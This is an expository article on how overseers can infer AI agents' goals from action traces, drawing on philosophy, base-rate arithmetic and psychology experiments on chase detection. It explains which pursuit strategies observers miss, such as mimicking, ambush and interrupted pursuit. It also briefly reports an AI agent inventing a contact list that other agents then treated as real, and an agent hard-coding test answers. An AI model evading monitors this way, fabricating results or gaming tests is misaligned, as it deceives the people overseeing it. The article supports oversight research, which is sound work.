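# Inferring the goals of AI agents from their actions: pursuit, evasion and cooperation

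## What an overseer sees and what it has to infer

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Zoologists do this with animals, as everyone does with other people. It has also become a problem in supervising AI, because the overseer of a group of AI agents often has only a record of their actions.

Two agents move across a floor plan, A in front and B behind. Each time a camera samples their positions, B is still behind A but a little closer. B may be chasing A, escorting it (perhaps because A carries something valuable), or independently heading for the same door. The positions recorded so far fit all three explanations, but only a chase is a reason to stop B.

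The problem is older than AI. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a 1950 version by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in which a car follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a human being or a set of sensors and mechanical controls drove the car. Their earlier work suggests that it would make little difference. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying any object through its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and how that output relates to its input (the outside events that modify the object), leaving out its internal structure. They held that this analysis applies equally to machines and living organisms.

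The *overseer* is the person or program that reads the records and judges what the agents are trying to do. A *trace* is the time-ordered record of an agent's observable actions and their effects. It leaves out the agent's reasoning text (the intermediate steps a language model writes before it acts) and its internal activations (the numerical states inside a neural network while it runs). For a group of agents, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems built from several language models, represents the trace as a sequence of pairs (i_t, u_t), where i_t is the agent active at step t and u_t is its action. *Behaviour-only inference* means inferring goals from traces alone.

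An agent's *goal* is the outcome its behaviour is organised to bring about, such that the agent would change its actions if the route to that outcome changed. *Ground truth* is the goal that an experimenter programmed, trained or instructed the agent to have, and researchers score an overseer's judgements against it. It is more reliable in some experiments than in others, because a dot running a chasing script certainly chases, while a language model told to cooperate may do something else.

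### Pattern and goal

"Pursuit", "evasion" and "cooperation" can describe either the pattern in an agent's recorded actions or what the agent would have done if things had gone differently.

| | As a pattern | As a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | The distance between B and A shrinks | B would adjust to keep closing in if A changed course |
| Evasion | The distance between A and B grows | A would adjust to stay away if B changed course |
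| Cooperation | The joint success of A and B rises | An agent would adjust to keep the joint result within reach if its partner changed course |

In a passage from *Principles of Psychology* reproduced in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. When nothing is in the way, both move in a straight line, so their traces look alike. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it forever, whereas Romeo climbs a wall that blocks his path. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed".

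*Discovering Agents* (2022) restates the point in causal terms, defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. The paper contrasts this with a rock that happens to block a stream. The rock may be in the best possible place to block the water, but it would not move if the water found another channel.

Pursuit is the easiest case in which to see that a pattern of movement and the goal it suggests can occur without each other. Suppose two warehouse robots are low on battery and head for the same charging station, the faster one behind. The distance between them shrinks at every step, but the rear robot isn't pursuing the front one. If the front robot turned into a side aisle, the rear one would carry on to the charger. An agent can also pursue another without getting closer, as when a slow pursuer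 keeps losing ground on a fast quarry. A good pursuer may not head straight for its target either. As Rosenblueth and colleagues observed, a cat starting after a running mouse heads for where the mouse is going to be.

For evasion there is an old story, in Somerset Maugham's telling, with which the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, opens his essay. A servant in Baghdad meets Death in the market, takes her gesture for a threat and gallops off to Samarra to escape. Death had only been surprised to see him in Baghdad, since she had an appointment with him that night in Samarra. The servant's goal is evasion and the distance closes all the same. (He has also misread a goal from a single movement, which is the overseer's own risk.)

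Joint success can likewise rise without any cooperation. Suppose a coding agent repairs a broken software library because its own tests fail, and a second agent's program, which uses the library, starts to work. The first agent would have made the same repair even if the second had switched to another library. Agents can also cooperate without joint success rising. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which language-model agents share a digital environment. Four agents were organising an event together when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet, another of the four, went to look for the list and created an empty file with a fitting name, and every agent that came across the file then treated it as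 proof that the list was real. The four spent four days searching for the list while humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist. They were cooperating on a shared assignment, but an overseer who looked only for rising joint success would not have detected it.

### Three claims an overseer may make

An overseer who reports that "B is pursuing A" may be making any of three claims, and evidence that settles one may not help settle another.

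The most modest claim is that a pattern is present. An overseer can settle this by measuring whether the distance in the trace fell over the last fifty samples. People can disagree about thresholds and how long the fall must last, but the claim involves no judgment about what B is like.

It is harder to say which goal produced the pattern, because that depends on what B would have done if A had turned. A trace in which A never turns contains no direct evidence of that. The overseer has to find or create a moment at which chasing, escorting and heading for the door would lead to different moves. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) takes the second approach, assessing an agent's intentions from its behaviour under different interventions in its environment. A record can settle which goal an agent had only if that goal is *identifiable* from it, meaning that no other goal would have produced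 the same record.

The most demanding claim is that the goal predicts what B will do in a new situation, such as in another building or with other agents around. This can fail even when the overseer has inferred the goal correctly. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that two agents can have the same goal and behave identically in every recorded situation, yet act differently in a new one because their beliefs about how the world works differ.

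The distinction matters in practice for software agents. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, use the term *equifinality* for cases in which agents reach the same outcome in different ways. In one of their examples, two agents must fix a bug so that the code passes its tests. One agent hard-codes the answers to the failing tests, while the other finds and repairs the underlying fault. Both score full marks, but only the second repair is likely to work on inputs outside the tests. The trace helps to tell the agents apart here because their edits differ. The A and B case is harder because the goals differ but the traces so far are the same.

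### Treating a system as if it had goals

On Dennett's account, which much of the later technical work takes as its starting point, saying that B "wants" something does not assume that B has a mind. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how one might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. One could trace the physics of its circuits (the physical stance), or read its program and assume that it runs as designed (the design stance). Neither is manageable for a good chess program, but one can predict its moves by asking which would be most rational given the goal of winning, the rules and the information the machine has about the board. In this approach, called the intentional stance, the predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and expects it to act accordingly.

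Under Dennett's definition, a system qualifies if someone can predict it by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He was explicit that this does not mean such systems "really have beliefs and desires". Ascribing them is a pragmatic choice, which the same person can drop when the machine needs repair. By 1981 he had gone further and argued that any system this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. Even this bolder thesis sets no condition on the system's internals, and *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any such system as intentional "whatever its innards". Reid and colleagues adopt a similar convention for language-model agents. When they say that an agent plans, they mean that its outputs would be associated with planning if a human had produced them.

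The intentional stance is easy to apply, which is a difficulty for an overseer. Dennett applies it to thermostats, to clams, and to lightning, which an electrician described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. Requiring that an agent would adjust its behaviour rules out fewer systems than one might hope. A thermostat adjusts, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* acknowledges that its own definition may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems. *Agents and Devices* (2018) tries to settle the choice of stance by testing whether a goal or a mechanism explains the behaviour better. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which uses only externally observable behaviour, doubts that such a line between agents and non-agents can be drawn even in principle, and notes that there are in general many ways to interpret one system as an agent. The second observation matters more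 for oversight. An overseer can stop B without knowing whether it is "really" an agent, but if chasing and escorting both predict B's moves so far, the stance's success at prediction does not show which goal B has.

### How to score an overseer

When experimenters know the ground truth, they can measure an overseer's mistakes with two rates. The *hit rate* is the share of true cases that the overseer recognises, such as the share of pairs in which B really chases A that it labels "chase". The *false alarm rate* is the share of all other pairs that it wrongly labels "chase". Neither rate means much alone, because an overseer that labels every pair "chase" has a perfect hit rate but is useless.

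What an alarm is worth also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the behaviour is among all the cases the overseer looks at. Suppose an overseer has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and looks at 10,000 pairs of agents, of which 100 contain a chase. It flags 90 of the real chases. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900 pairs, which makes 495 false alarms. Of its 585 alarms, about 15% are correct. In general, with hit rate h, false alarm rate f and base rate b, the share of correct alarms is

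hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

If half of the pairs contained a chase, about 95% of the same overseer's alarms would be correct. Chases are far more common in many laboratory experiments than they would be in an overseer's actual work, so an overseer that scores well in the laboratory can still perform poorly in use.

### When there is no floor plan

Most agents that companies now deploy have no position in space. They are language models that repeatedly plan a step, act through a software tool and observe the result. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure, describes what an observer gets at each step of such a system: the input, the output, the acting agent's identity and the step number, with no spatial distances between them.

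Suppose one software agent, B, opens every file a minute after another agent, A, saves it. B may be after something that A handles, it may have the job of checking A's work, or both may be serving the same customer request. These possibilities correspond to the chase, the escort and the shared door, but here an overseer has no shrinking distance to notice. Trades are no easier to interpret, since a program that sells just after another may be copying it or reacting to the same news.

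An overseer can construct a distance, such as the share of files that both agents touch or the delay between A's trade and B's. But the overseer has then chosen what counts as approach, and a different measure may show none. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite correlation "in time or in space" with another object or event. Software traces still record time, and they also record content that a path on a plane lacks, such as the text of a message or the lines of code that an agent changed. But a message in which B offers A help is just another action in the trace, and B might send it whether or not it was helping. Findings about people who watch moving dots cannot be assumed to apply to software traces.

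### Why groups make the question practical

An overseer that checks every pair of agents for pursuit will raise many false alarms when there are many agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, so a false alarm rate of 5% would produce nearly 25,000 alarms even if no agent were chasing another. Human reviewers who face more activity than they can check begin to trust the automated output, tire of approving requests and stop noticing errors, which Reid and colleagues call "oversight saturation".

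Reid and colleagues point out that planning and decisions in a multi-agent system are spread across the separate contexts of many agents, so no single log holds the whole chain. They distinguish three ways the search for a cause then fails. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but the decisive step is hard to pick out. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm came from the interaction of many actions that were each reasonable. Better logging helps with the first two problems, but in the third case there may be no agent with a harmful goal for an overseer to find.

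Research on debugging has the same problem, even though the goal there is usually known and only the mistake has to be found. *CoLFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures in groups of language-model agents, notes that judging whether a single step was an error requires knowing that step's requirements and inputs, which may be in other agents' records. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) adds that attribution is difficult when logs record the surface of the interactions but not which information flowed where. An overseer who wants to know *why* an agent acted needs at least as much information.

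It is less clear how many organisations face this today. Reid and colleagues consulted industry and found that, as of mid-2026, few organisations deliberately build systems of connected agents. The exceptions were coding tools, which already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel, and office assistants that act for different employees and interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

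## How well people name the intention behind recorded motion

Psychologists have studied how people read intentions into bare movement since at least the 1940s. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduate women a stop-motion film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The experimenters asked a first group of 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 saw the shapes as living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds.

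A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as persons and answered ten questions about them. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, quarrelsome or something similar. Thirty-three thought the disc entered the house for protection or to get away from the fight. Half told a story of two men fighting over a woman, but one student saw an angry mother punishing two children for coming home late.

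These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because the cardboard shapes had no real intentions to check the answers against. Heider and Simmel said they were not testing whether responses were correct, but wanted to know which features of the motion produced which interpretation. Some of the agreement came from the questions, since "Why did the two triangles fight?" presupposes a fight, although the first group reported one without that prompt. Parovel (2023), in *Perceiving animacy from kinematics*, a review of this research, adds that free descriptions cannot separate what viewers see from what they infer afterwards. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, published about 75 years after Heider and Simmel's study, tested again whether moving shapes evoke spontaneous social descriptions, using 32 new films and 66 viewers.

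Heider and Simmel's film bears directly on the case of A in front and B behind. They noted that when two shapes move in the same direction without touching, viewers see a chase if they take the rear shape as the source of the movement, and see the front shape leading if they take that one as the source. Which they see depends on the rest of the story. Near the end of the film, the large triangle goes twice around the house behind the other two shapes. Almost everyone called this a chase, having already watched the large triangle beat the small one in a fight.

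A third group of 44 saw the film backwards, so that the small triangle and the disc now moved behind the large triangle. Nine of them clearly attributed this movement to either the pair or the large triangle. Although all nine saw the same motion, four wrote that the pair was chasing the large triangle, which they had taken for a coward, a wrongdoer or someone timid or cautious. The other five wrote that the large triangle was leading the pair, and one of these took it for a good businessman showing off his house. An overseer who has already decided what sort of agent B is may likewise interpret an ambiguous stretch of B's trace to fit that view.

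### Scoring viewers against an instruction

To score viewers' answers, researchers need to know the purpose behind the motion. *Understanding Intentions in Animacy Displays Derived from Human Motion* (McAleer, 2006) describes a 1999 experiment in which Blythe, Todd and Miller had two players in separate rooms each control an animated ant, with instructions to pursue, evade, court, be courted, fight or play. New viewers then chose among the six labels and were right 49% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 30% when the researchers removed one ant from the display, so viewers were relying heavily on how the ants moved in relation to each other.

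Instructions to players are imperfect ground truth, since a player may misunderstand "court" or perform it badly. The same researchers changed how they produced the motion in a later study, *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone* (Barrett, Todd and colleagues, 2005). They again put two players in separate rooms in Berlin, and each used a mouse to steer an arrowhead on an otherwise empty screen. The software gave the arrowheads momentum and a top speed so that they moved more like bodies than like cursors. The six categories were now chasing, courting, following, guarding, fighting and playing. Most covered two roles, so in a "chasing" trial one player pursued and the other evaded.

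In the 1999 study, the experimenters told the players how to carry out each intention (chasing, for example, meant moving quickly to intercept the other player). This time the players received only the label and had to move so that an observer could easily recognise the intention. A third participant, the judge, watched from another room and picked one of the six labels after each 90-second trial. If the label was right, all three found out immediately and earned one Deutschmark, then worth about 50 US cents.

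Ten such groups produced 240 recordings, 40 for each category. Barrett and colleagues kept 24 of them, the four in each category that judges had recognised best, and cut each to 40 seconds. Twelve other German-speaking adults then watched all 24. They could change their answer during a recording and earned more the longer they held the right one. Counting only their final answers, they were right 75% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

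The rows below show the players' instructions, and the columns show the viewers' judgements. Each row covers 48 judgements, because 12 viewers each judged four recordings. Viewers gave no answer in four of the 288 cases.

| Instruction | Chasing | Courting | Following | Guarding | Fighting | Playing | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing | 42 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 88% |
| Courting | 0 | 41 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 85% |
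| Following | 7 | 1 | 38 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 79% |
| Guarding | 2 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 2 | 12 | 63% |
| Fighting | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 33 | 6 | 69% |
| Playing | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 31 | 65% |
| False alarm rate | 7% | 2% | 1% | 5% | 4% | 10% | |

Viewers took guarding for playing in a quarter of cases. They took following for chasing seven times but made the opposite mistake only once. They never confused chasing with courting, even though one party approaches the other in both. Barrett and colleagues suggest that viewers mistake other activities for play because play rehearses those activities and so contains pieces of them. They also expected many false alarms for chasing, on the evolutionary argument that missing a predator is more harmful than fleeing from nothing. The experiment wasn't designed to test either explanation. Each category also had only four recordings, so one ambiguous recording could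 account for most of the seven cases in which viewers took following for chasing.

### Children and the Shuar

Barrett and colleagues gave an easier version of the task to 36 German children aged three to five. It used dots, 20-second clips and only four categories (chasing, following, fighting and playing). For each clip the child chose between two labels, so guessing would score 50%. The three-year-olds did no better than chance, while the four-year-olds scored 64% and the five-year-olds 63%. Across all ages, the children recognised only 40% of the chases. The researchers suspected that this was because of the German word used for chasing, *verfolgen*, which some children asked them to define.

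The word cannot be the whole explanation, because chasing was also the weakest category for 40 German adults who did the same task. They scored 80% overall but 73% on chasing. Chasing had been the best category in the six-label experiment, which used clips from the same recordings. How well people recognise a chase evidently depends on how much of it they see and which alternatives they can choose from, so no single hit rate for chasing applies to every task.

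The players and viewers had all come from Berlin, so the players might have been using hints that only people with the same cartoons and driving habits would understand. To test this, in the last experiment Barrett gave the four-category task to 23 adults among the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon and had almost no experience with computers. They scored 79%, compared with 80% for the Germans. Their mistakes were also similar, with both groups giving the most false alarms for playing and the next most for chasing.

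This is good evidence against a purely local code, but it doesn't rule out deliberate signals in the motion, since a mime can exaggerate a chase in a way that people anywhere will recognise.

### What separated the categories

Barrett and colleagues measured seven properties of the recordings that a viewer might use. Two were speed and rate of turning, each averaged over both arrowheads. The other five were the distance between the arrowheads, their differences in speed, rate of turning and heading, and the angle between one arrowhead's heading and the direction to the other.

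In both chasing and following, one arrowhead was behind the other and they pointed in nearly the same direction, but chasers averaged 740 pixels per second and followers 137. The arrowheads were also farther apart in a chase (340 pixels against 149), so an overseer who treated closeness as a sign of pursuit would have mistaken followers for chasers. Fleeing players turned more than their pursuers did, and fighters turned most. In courtship, the courting player moved at 612 pixels per second and the courted one at 239.

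Simple rules can use these cues about as well as people do. McAleer describes one from the 1999 study that checks the cues one at a time, starting with average speed, and stops as soon as they are enough to choose a category. A neural network given all seven cues reached 82% accuracy on the ants, compared with 49% for human viewers, so the ants' paths held more information about the instructions than people extracted. But the network had learned from labelled examples of the same game, and an overseer watching unfamiliar agents usually has none.

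Someone relying on these cues could easily miss a pursuer. Speed largely distinguished chasing from following, but an agent can try to catch another without moving fast. A patient pursuer that stays 150 pixels behind its target at walking pace would have the same measurements as a follower.

### What the 75% measures

The Berlin players had good reason not to be patient, because they earned money only when the judge recognised what they were doing. They also had four attempts at each category, with feedback, to learn what worked. A pursuer in the wild, or a program that quietly collects what another program produces, has no such incentive to be recognised. Recognition may make no difference to it, or it may do better if nobody notices.

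The payment also changed what the players were trying to do. A chaser earned nothing for catching the other arrowhead, and both players gained equally when the judge answered "chasing". Both players' goal was therefore to have the chase recognised, so the 75% is the rate at which viewers recognise a *performance* of chasing or guarding. Barrett and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the experiment "could be viewed as a communication task". The Shuar result addresses the cultural version of the objection but not this one.

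The choice of recordings also raised the figure. The viewers saw only the clearest tenth, chosen because earlier judges had identified the intentions in them correctly, and the paper gives no accuracy for the other 216. Discarding ambiguous cases makes sense when testing whether people can recognise intentions from motion at all, but an overseer has to judge those cases too, and needs the most help with them.

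The second study changed payment, selection and the set of categories together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the rise from 49% to 75%. I would treat 75% as close to the best that untrained viewers can do with six labels, and I would expect them to do worse on motion that nobody produced for viewers.

### People filmed on a stage

McAleer tested the same six categories, with courting renamed flirting, using the recorded movements of real people. He filmed two actors on a stage from above and from the side, and software reduced them to two circles. The actors followed a script for each intention rather than performing for a judge, and viewers saw a single performance of each. Seventeen students chose among the six labels and were right 52% of the time from above and 37% from the side, where the circles mostly slide left and right and the distance between the actors is hard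 to estimate. Marking which circle was which and drawing the edges of the stage raised overall accuracy only from 44% to 49%.

From above, viewers recognised 54% of the chasing displays and called another 38% "following", because the scripts for the two were similar. In both, one actor went round the stage behind the other without catching up, and the main difference was that the actors jogged when chasing and walked when following. Without the players' fivefold difference in speed, the two categories were much less distinct.

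In another of McAleer's experiments, viewers were as accurate after five seconds of footage as after about thirty.

McAleer also tried recordings of two men performing a modern dance. People who watched the original video described a dance, and people who saw only the men's silhouettes often described a fight or a martial art. Those who saw two moving blocks described random motion. Viewers in that experiment were also operating a rating slider, and when McAleer removed the slider in a later experiment, some described the blocks as if they were alive. The dancers moved deliberately throughout, but viewers could not recover their purpose from position alone.

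Unlike the motion in the Berlin study, this motion involved no prize or selection, but all of it was still acted by people who knew which intention they were supposed to display.

### What a verdict of "chasing" is worth

In the Berlin experiment, viewers answered "chasing" 59 times and were right 42 times, or 71%. The base rate there was one in six.

Suppose instead that one pair in 100 is chasing. Among 4,800 pairs there are then 48 chases, and viewers with the Berlin hit rate would recognise 42 of them. In the experiment they also gave 17 false alarms in the 240 trials that showed something else, which is about 7%. Applied to the remaining 4,752 pairs, that rate produces about 337 false alarms. Of 379 "chasing" verdicts, 42 would be correct:

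(0.875 × 0.01) / (0.875 × 0.01 + 0.071 × 0.99) ≈ 0.11.

If 1% of pairs involve a chase, about 11% of the verdicts of "chase" would be right, even with motion that the players had made as clear as they could. With the rates from McAleer's overhead displays (54% hits and about 8% false alarms), about 6% would be right. An 11% chance of a chase, up from 1%, is a reason to look more closely at a pair but a poor reason to stop one of the agents.

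The 11% figure also depends on the other pairs being divided equally among the five remaining activities. If they were all following each other, the false alarm rate would be 7 in 48 and about 6% of the chase verdicts would be right. If they were all guarding or fighting, the share would be closer to 18%. An overseer therefore needs to know both how common chases are and what the other pairs are usually doing.

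Neither the Berlin recordings nor McAleer's six scripts included pairs of unrelated agents, the most ordinary case, and viewers had no "none of these" option. They would have had to label two robots heading separately for the same charger as chasing, following or something else on the list. These experiments therefore give no false alarm rate for unrelated pairs. Visual-search studies, which hide one pursuer among many moving objects, come closer to measuring it.

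## How well people detect a pursuer among other moving objects

The viewers in Barrett and colleagues' experiments knew which two arrowheads to watch and had six labels to choose from. Someone overseeing many agents usually must first notice that one agent is pursuing another. Psychologists study this with a visual search task, in which a viewer watches moving discs on a screen and has to find the one (the "wolf") that is chasing another (the "sheep").

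In this task the viewer either picks the right disc or doesn't, so experimenters don't have to ask what the discs seem to be doing, which largely avoids Parovel's objection to free descriptions. But someone who sees a hunter can get the same score as someone who merely looks for a shrinking distance. That matters to psychologists, who want to know whether people perceive intention, but much less to an overseer who only needs to find the pursuer.

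### The wolf and the sheep

Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) developed the task in *The psychophysics of chasing*. Ji, Ward and Green (2023) describe the basic version in *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*. On some trials, one disc (the wolf) chased another (the sheep) among randomly moving discs, and on other trials every disc moved randomly. Viewers judged whether a wolf was present and, if so, which disc it was.

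Viewers might identify the wolf just because it moves as if it were heading somewhere. Gao and colleagues therefore included a control in which the wolf followed an invisible target, so that it moved as it would in a real chase but without any relation to the visible sheep. If viewers report a chase only when the wolf follows the visible sheep, they must be responding to how the two discs move in relation to each other.

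Gao and colleagues also used an avoidance task, in which the participant steers the sheep and tries not to get caught. The wolf looks like the other discs, so the participant has to identify it before knowing which way to flee.

### Indirect and interrupted pursuit

In the simplest chase, the wolf always heads straight for the sheep. Gao and colleagues made the chase less direct by varying the *chasing subtlety*, the largest angle by which the wolf's heading may depart from the straight line to the sheep. At a subtlety of 0°, the wolf follows that line exactly, and at 30° it may head anywhere up to 30° to either side of it.

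A wolf can be fairly indirect and still make good progress. If its headings are spread evenly over the permitted range, the average share of its speed that carries it towards the sheep is

sin θ / θ,

where θ is the subtlety in radians. That comes to 95% at 30°, 83% at 60° and 64% at 90°. Even at 90° the wolf never turns its back on the sheep, and it would soon reach one that stood still.

Viewers were by far the most accurate when the wolf headed straight for the sheep, and their accuracy fell as its heading became less direct. They missed some wolves that were pursuing the sheep.

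In *Chasing vs. stalking*, Gao and Scholl (2011) interrupted the pursuit instead. Participants steered the sheep while the wolf alternated between chasing it and doing something else. Ji and colleagues report that participants became significantly worse at escaping when the wolf spent less time chasing and more time moving randomly. Participants probably did not recognise the wolf and so did not flee, since a wolf that chases less should otherwise be easier to escape.

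According to the summary in *Intact animacy perception during chase detection in ASD*, a later study that set out to replicate the effect of chasing subtlety, Gao and Scholl found that detection also depended on what the wolf did between bouts of pursuit and on how the bouts were grouped in time. They concluded that the visual system can actively reject the interpretation that a disc is chasing. On this view, a stretch of random motion counts as evidence against a chase, so people may fail to detect a pursuer that often breaks off.

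### Pursuers steered by people

The wolves in these experiments all followed a simple program, whether or not their pursuit was interrupted. In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues compared a program-controlled wolf with wolves steered by people. Ten research assistants used keyboards to make the recordings. One assistant controlled the sheep and tried to avoid capture. The wolf was controlled either by another assistant, who was told to catch the sheep, or by a program that always chose the permitted direction closest to a straight line to the sheep. The sheep moved 1.5 times as fast as the wolf, and 19 other discs of the wolf's size, colour and speed moved at random.

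Eighty-one students then watched 72 clips of 5 to 15 seconds. The sheep was a green disc, and the 20 other discs were white and numbered. After each clip, students entered the number of the disc they thought was chasing the sheep. The researchers had cut at least the last second from every recording so that students could not pick whichever disc ended up next to the sheep.

The students correctly picked the programmed wolf in 46% of clips and the human one in 27%. Guessing evenly among the 20 discs would be right 5% of the time. If students guessed this way whenever they had not spotted the wolf, they spotted the human wolf in about 23% of clips, or (0.27 − 0.05) / 0.95, and the programmed one in about 43%.

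The human wolves were hard to find even though they were good at chasing. Ji and colleagues wanted equal numbers of clips in which the wolf did and did not eventually catch the sheep, but found very few recordings in which a human wolf failed. The players also had no stated reason to hide from an audience, since their task was only to catch the sheep. An agent trying to avoid notice could well be harder to find.

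The students' task was easier than an overseer's in two ways. They knew that every clip contained a wolf, and they knew which disc it was chasing, so only 20 discs could be the wolf. If the sheep had been white too, the 21 discs would have formed 420 possible pairs of chaser and target. Because every clip contained a chase, the experiment didn't measure how often people report a chase in a crowd where there is none.

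### Three ways to catch a sheep

People controlling the wolf mix their strategies, so Ji and colleagues programmed three pure strategies for the wolf in a second experiment with 42 new participants. The sheep now circled the edge of the display.

The direct wolf headed for wherever the sheep was. The intercepting wolf projected the sheep's path, including its turns at the corners, and headed for a point where it could cut the sheep off. The mimicking wolf copied the sheep's moves, going left when the sheep went left. The intercepting and mimicking wolves both switched to a direct chase once the sheep came within about a fifth of the display's width.

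Simulations showed how often each strategy succeeded:

| Strategy | Sheep caught | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38% | Easiest |
| Interception | 85% | Intermediate |
| Mimicking | 99% | Hardest |

The strategies that made the wolf easier to detect were less successful at catching the sheep. The direct wolf mostly failed because the sheep was faster and slipped past it. Mimicking works because a wolf that copies a leftward run ends up against the left wall, where the circling sheep eventually comes to it. On the way there, the wolf may be moving away from the sheep, which a viewer can easily take as a sign that it isn't chasing.

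It is debatable whether people who overlooked the mimicking wolf had missed a pursuit. This program would never close the distance on an open plain, where Ji and colleagues concede it would be less useful. At least until the sheep comes close, the program can be read either as having the goal of catching it or as merely copying, with the walls turning the copying into captures. This objection doesn't apply to the interception result, because that wolf computes where to meet its target, or to the human wolves, who were told to catch the sheep.

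Some players in the pilot work ambushed the sheep, moving to a spot where they could wait for it to come to them. This looked less like a chase than the behaviour of any of the three programs. Ji and colleagues call it highly intentional but expect that most detectors tuned to "chasing" motion would miss it. They did not test ambush separately. Once an ambusher has reached its spot, a trace shows it standing still while the sheep approaches, so an overseer judging by movement might mistake the sheep for the pursuer.

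### Crowds

In Ji and colleagues' second experiment, viewers found the wolf significantly more often among 10 other discs than among 19, whichever strategy it used. So a chase does not seem to stand out the way a red dot does among green ones, which is about as easy to find however many green dots there are.

Meyerhoff, Huff and Schwan (2013), in *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, measured search slopes, the extra time a search takes for each object added to the display. The slope was twice as steep for finding a chase as for finding objects of identical colour. They concluded that chases do not pop out, and that viewers have to search with effort through subsets of the objects. A person watching a busy display is therefore likely to miss a chase that would be obvious if the two agents were alone on the screen.

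Ji and colleagues suggest thinking of the search as a race, in which the viewer gathers evidence for each disc being the wolf and names the first disc with enough evidence. With more discs, a wrong one is more likely to win, and evidence for the wolf builds more slowly when it moves away from the sheep. The account fits their results, but they did not test it as a model.

### What viewers respond to

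Two controls in Ji and colleagues' experiments help identify the cue people use. From the second experiment on, each ordinary distractor chased its own invisible sheep instead of moving randomly, so all the discs moved in a similarly purposeful way. In the fourth experiment, the researchers also hid the real sheep and asked 45 new participants to find the wolf. The participants did no better than chance among 19 distractors and slightly worse than chance among 10. People could therefore find the wolf only through its relation to the sheep, not from its path alone.

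The other control shows that correlated movement alone is not enough for viewers to take a disc for the wolf. In every clip of the second experiment, one extra disc chased the sheep's mirror image, using the same strategy as the wolf. Its movements were as strongly correlated with the sheep's as the wolf's were, but they did not bring it closer to the sheep. When viewers picked a wrong disc, they chose this one only 0.55% of the time, compared with the 5% to 9% expected from random errors.

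Ji and colleagues included the mirror-chaser to test whether viewers respond to an intention to catch the sheep or to mere correlation. The result rules out mere correlation but doesn't establish that viewers respond to intention. The mirror-chaser almost always stayed far from the sheep, so viewers looking for a disc that was near the sheep or getting nearer would also have passed it over. The researchers take the result as a sign that proximity is an important cue. That would also explain why the mimicking wolf was the hardest to find, since it kept a roughly constant distance from the sheep until a wall stopped one of them.

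### Seeing a pursuit where there is none

The direction a shape points also influences whether people see a chase. Gao and colleagues showed this in 2009, and *The wolfpack effect* (Gao, McCarthy and Scholl, 2010) used it to create an illusion of pursuit. Several shapes with a visible front, such as darts, moved randomly but always pointed at a moving disc. People saw a pack hunting the disc, although the shapes' paths did not bring them closer to it.

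These viewers were partly right, because the shapes did respond to the disc. Each would have turned if the disc had gone another way. But the viewers misjudged the purpose of the response. A security camera that swivels to follow a visitor also responds to movement without trying to catch anyone. An overseer who sees one agent repeatedly checking another's status might similarly mistake monitoring for pursuit.

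In a more recent experiment, Kawabe (2025), *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings but not detection*, used the placement of eyes to imply which way an object was facing. This made the objects seem more alive to viewers but did not help them detect chasing. Eyes may be a weaker cue than the point of a dart, so this finding is compatible with the dart result. Together, the two results show that how alive an object looks is a poor guide to how well people can tell what it is doing.

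Some randomly moving objects look alive even when they have no front. Kawabe cites earlier work on dots whose random motion combines large, slow drifts with smaller, quicker jitters. People see these dots as animate, and medaka, a small fish, will try to prey on them.

Overall, the evidence suggests that people are good at detecting a nearby object that keeps heading for another and getting closer. They therefore often recognise direct pursuit, but they frequently miss pursuers that take shortcuts, pause or lie in wait. They can also mistake a shape that only keeps pointing at another for a pursuer. Ji and colleagues' simulations suggest that an overseer who looked for the same pattern of direct approach would do worst with the more capable pursuers.

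### Evasion

Much less is known about how well people detect evasion. The wolf-and-sheep studies nearly always focus on the wolf, and Ji and colleagues list avoidance among the behaviours still to be investigated. Barrett and colleagues' experiments do not measure detection of evasion separately, because their "chasing" label covered both the pursuer and the evader.

In their third experiment, Ji and colleagues coloured the wolf green in some blocks of trials and asked 40 participants which disc it was chasing. Participants identified the sheep 72% of the time, compared with 57% for the wolf in the usual version. This result does not show how well people detect evasion, because the sheep circled the edge of the display whatever the wolf did. The researchers also acknowledge that its regular path may have made it conspicuous among the other discs. Only the sheep that people steered in the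 first experiment tried to escape, and those were already marked in green.

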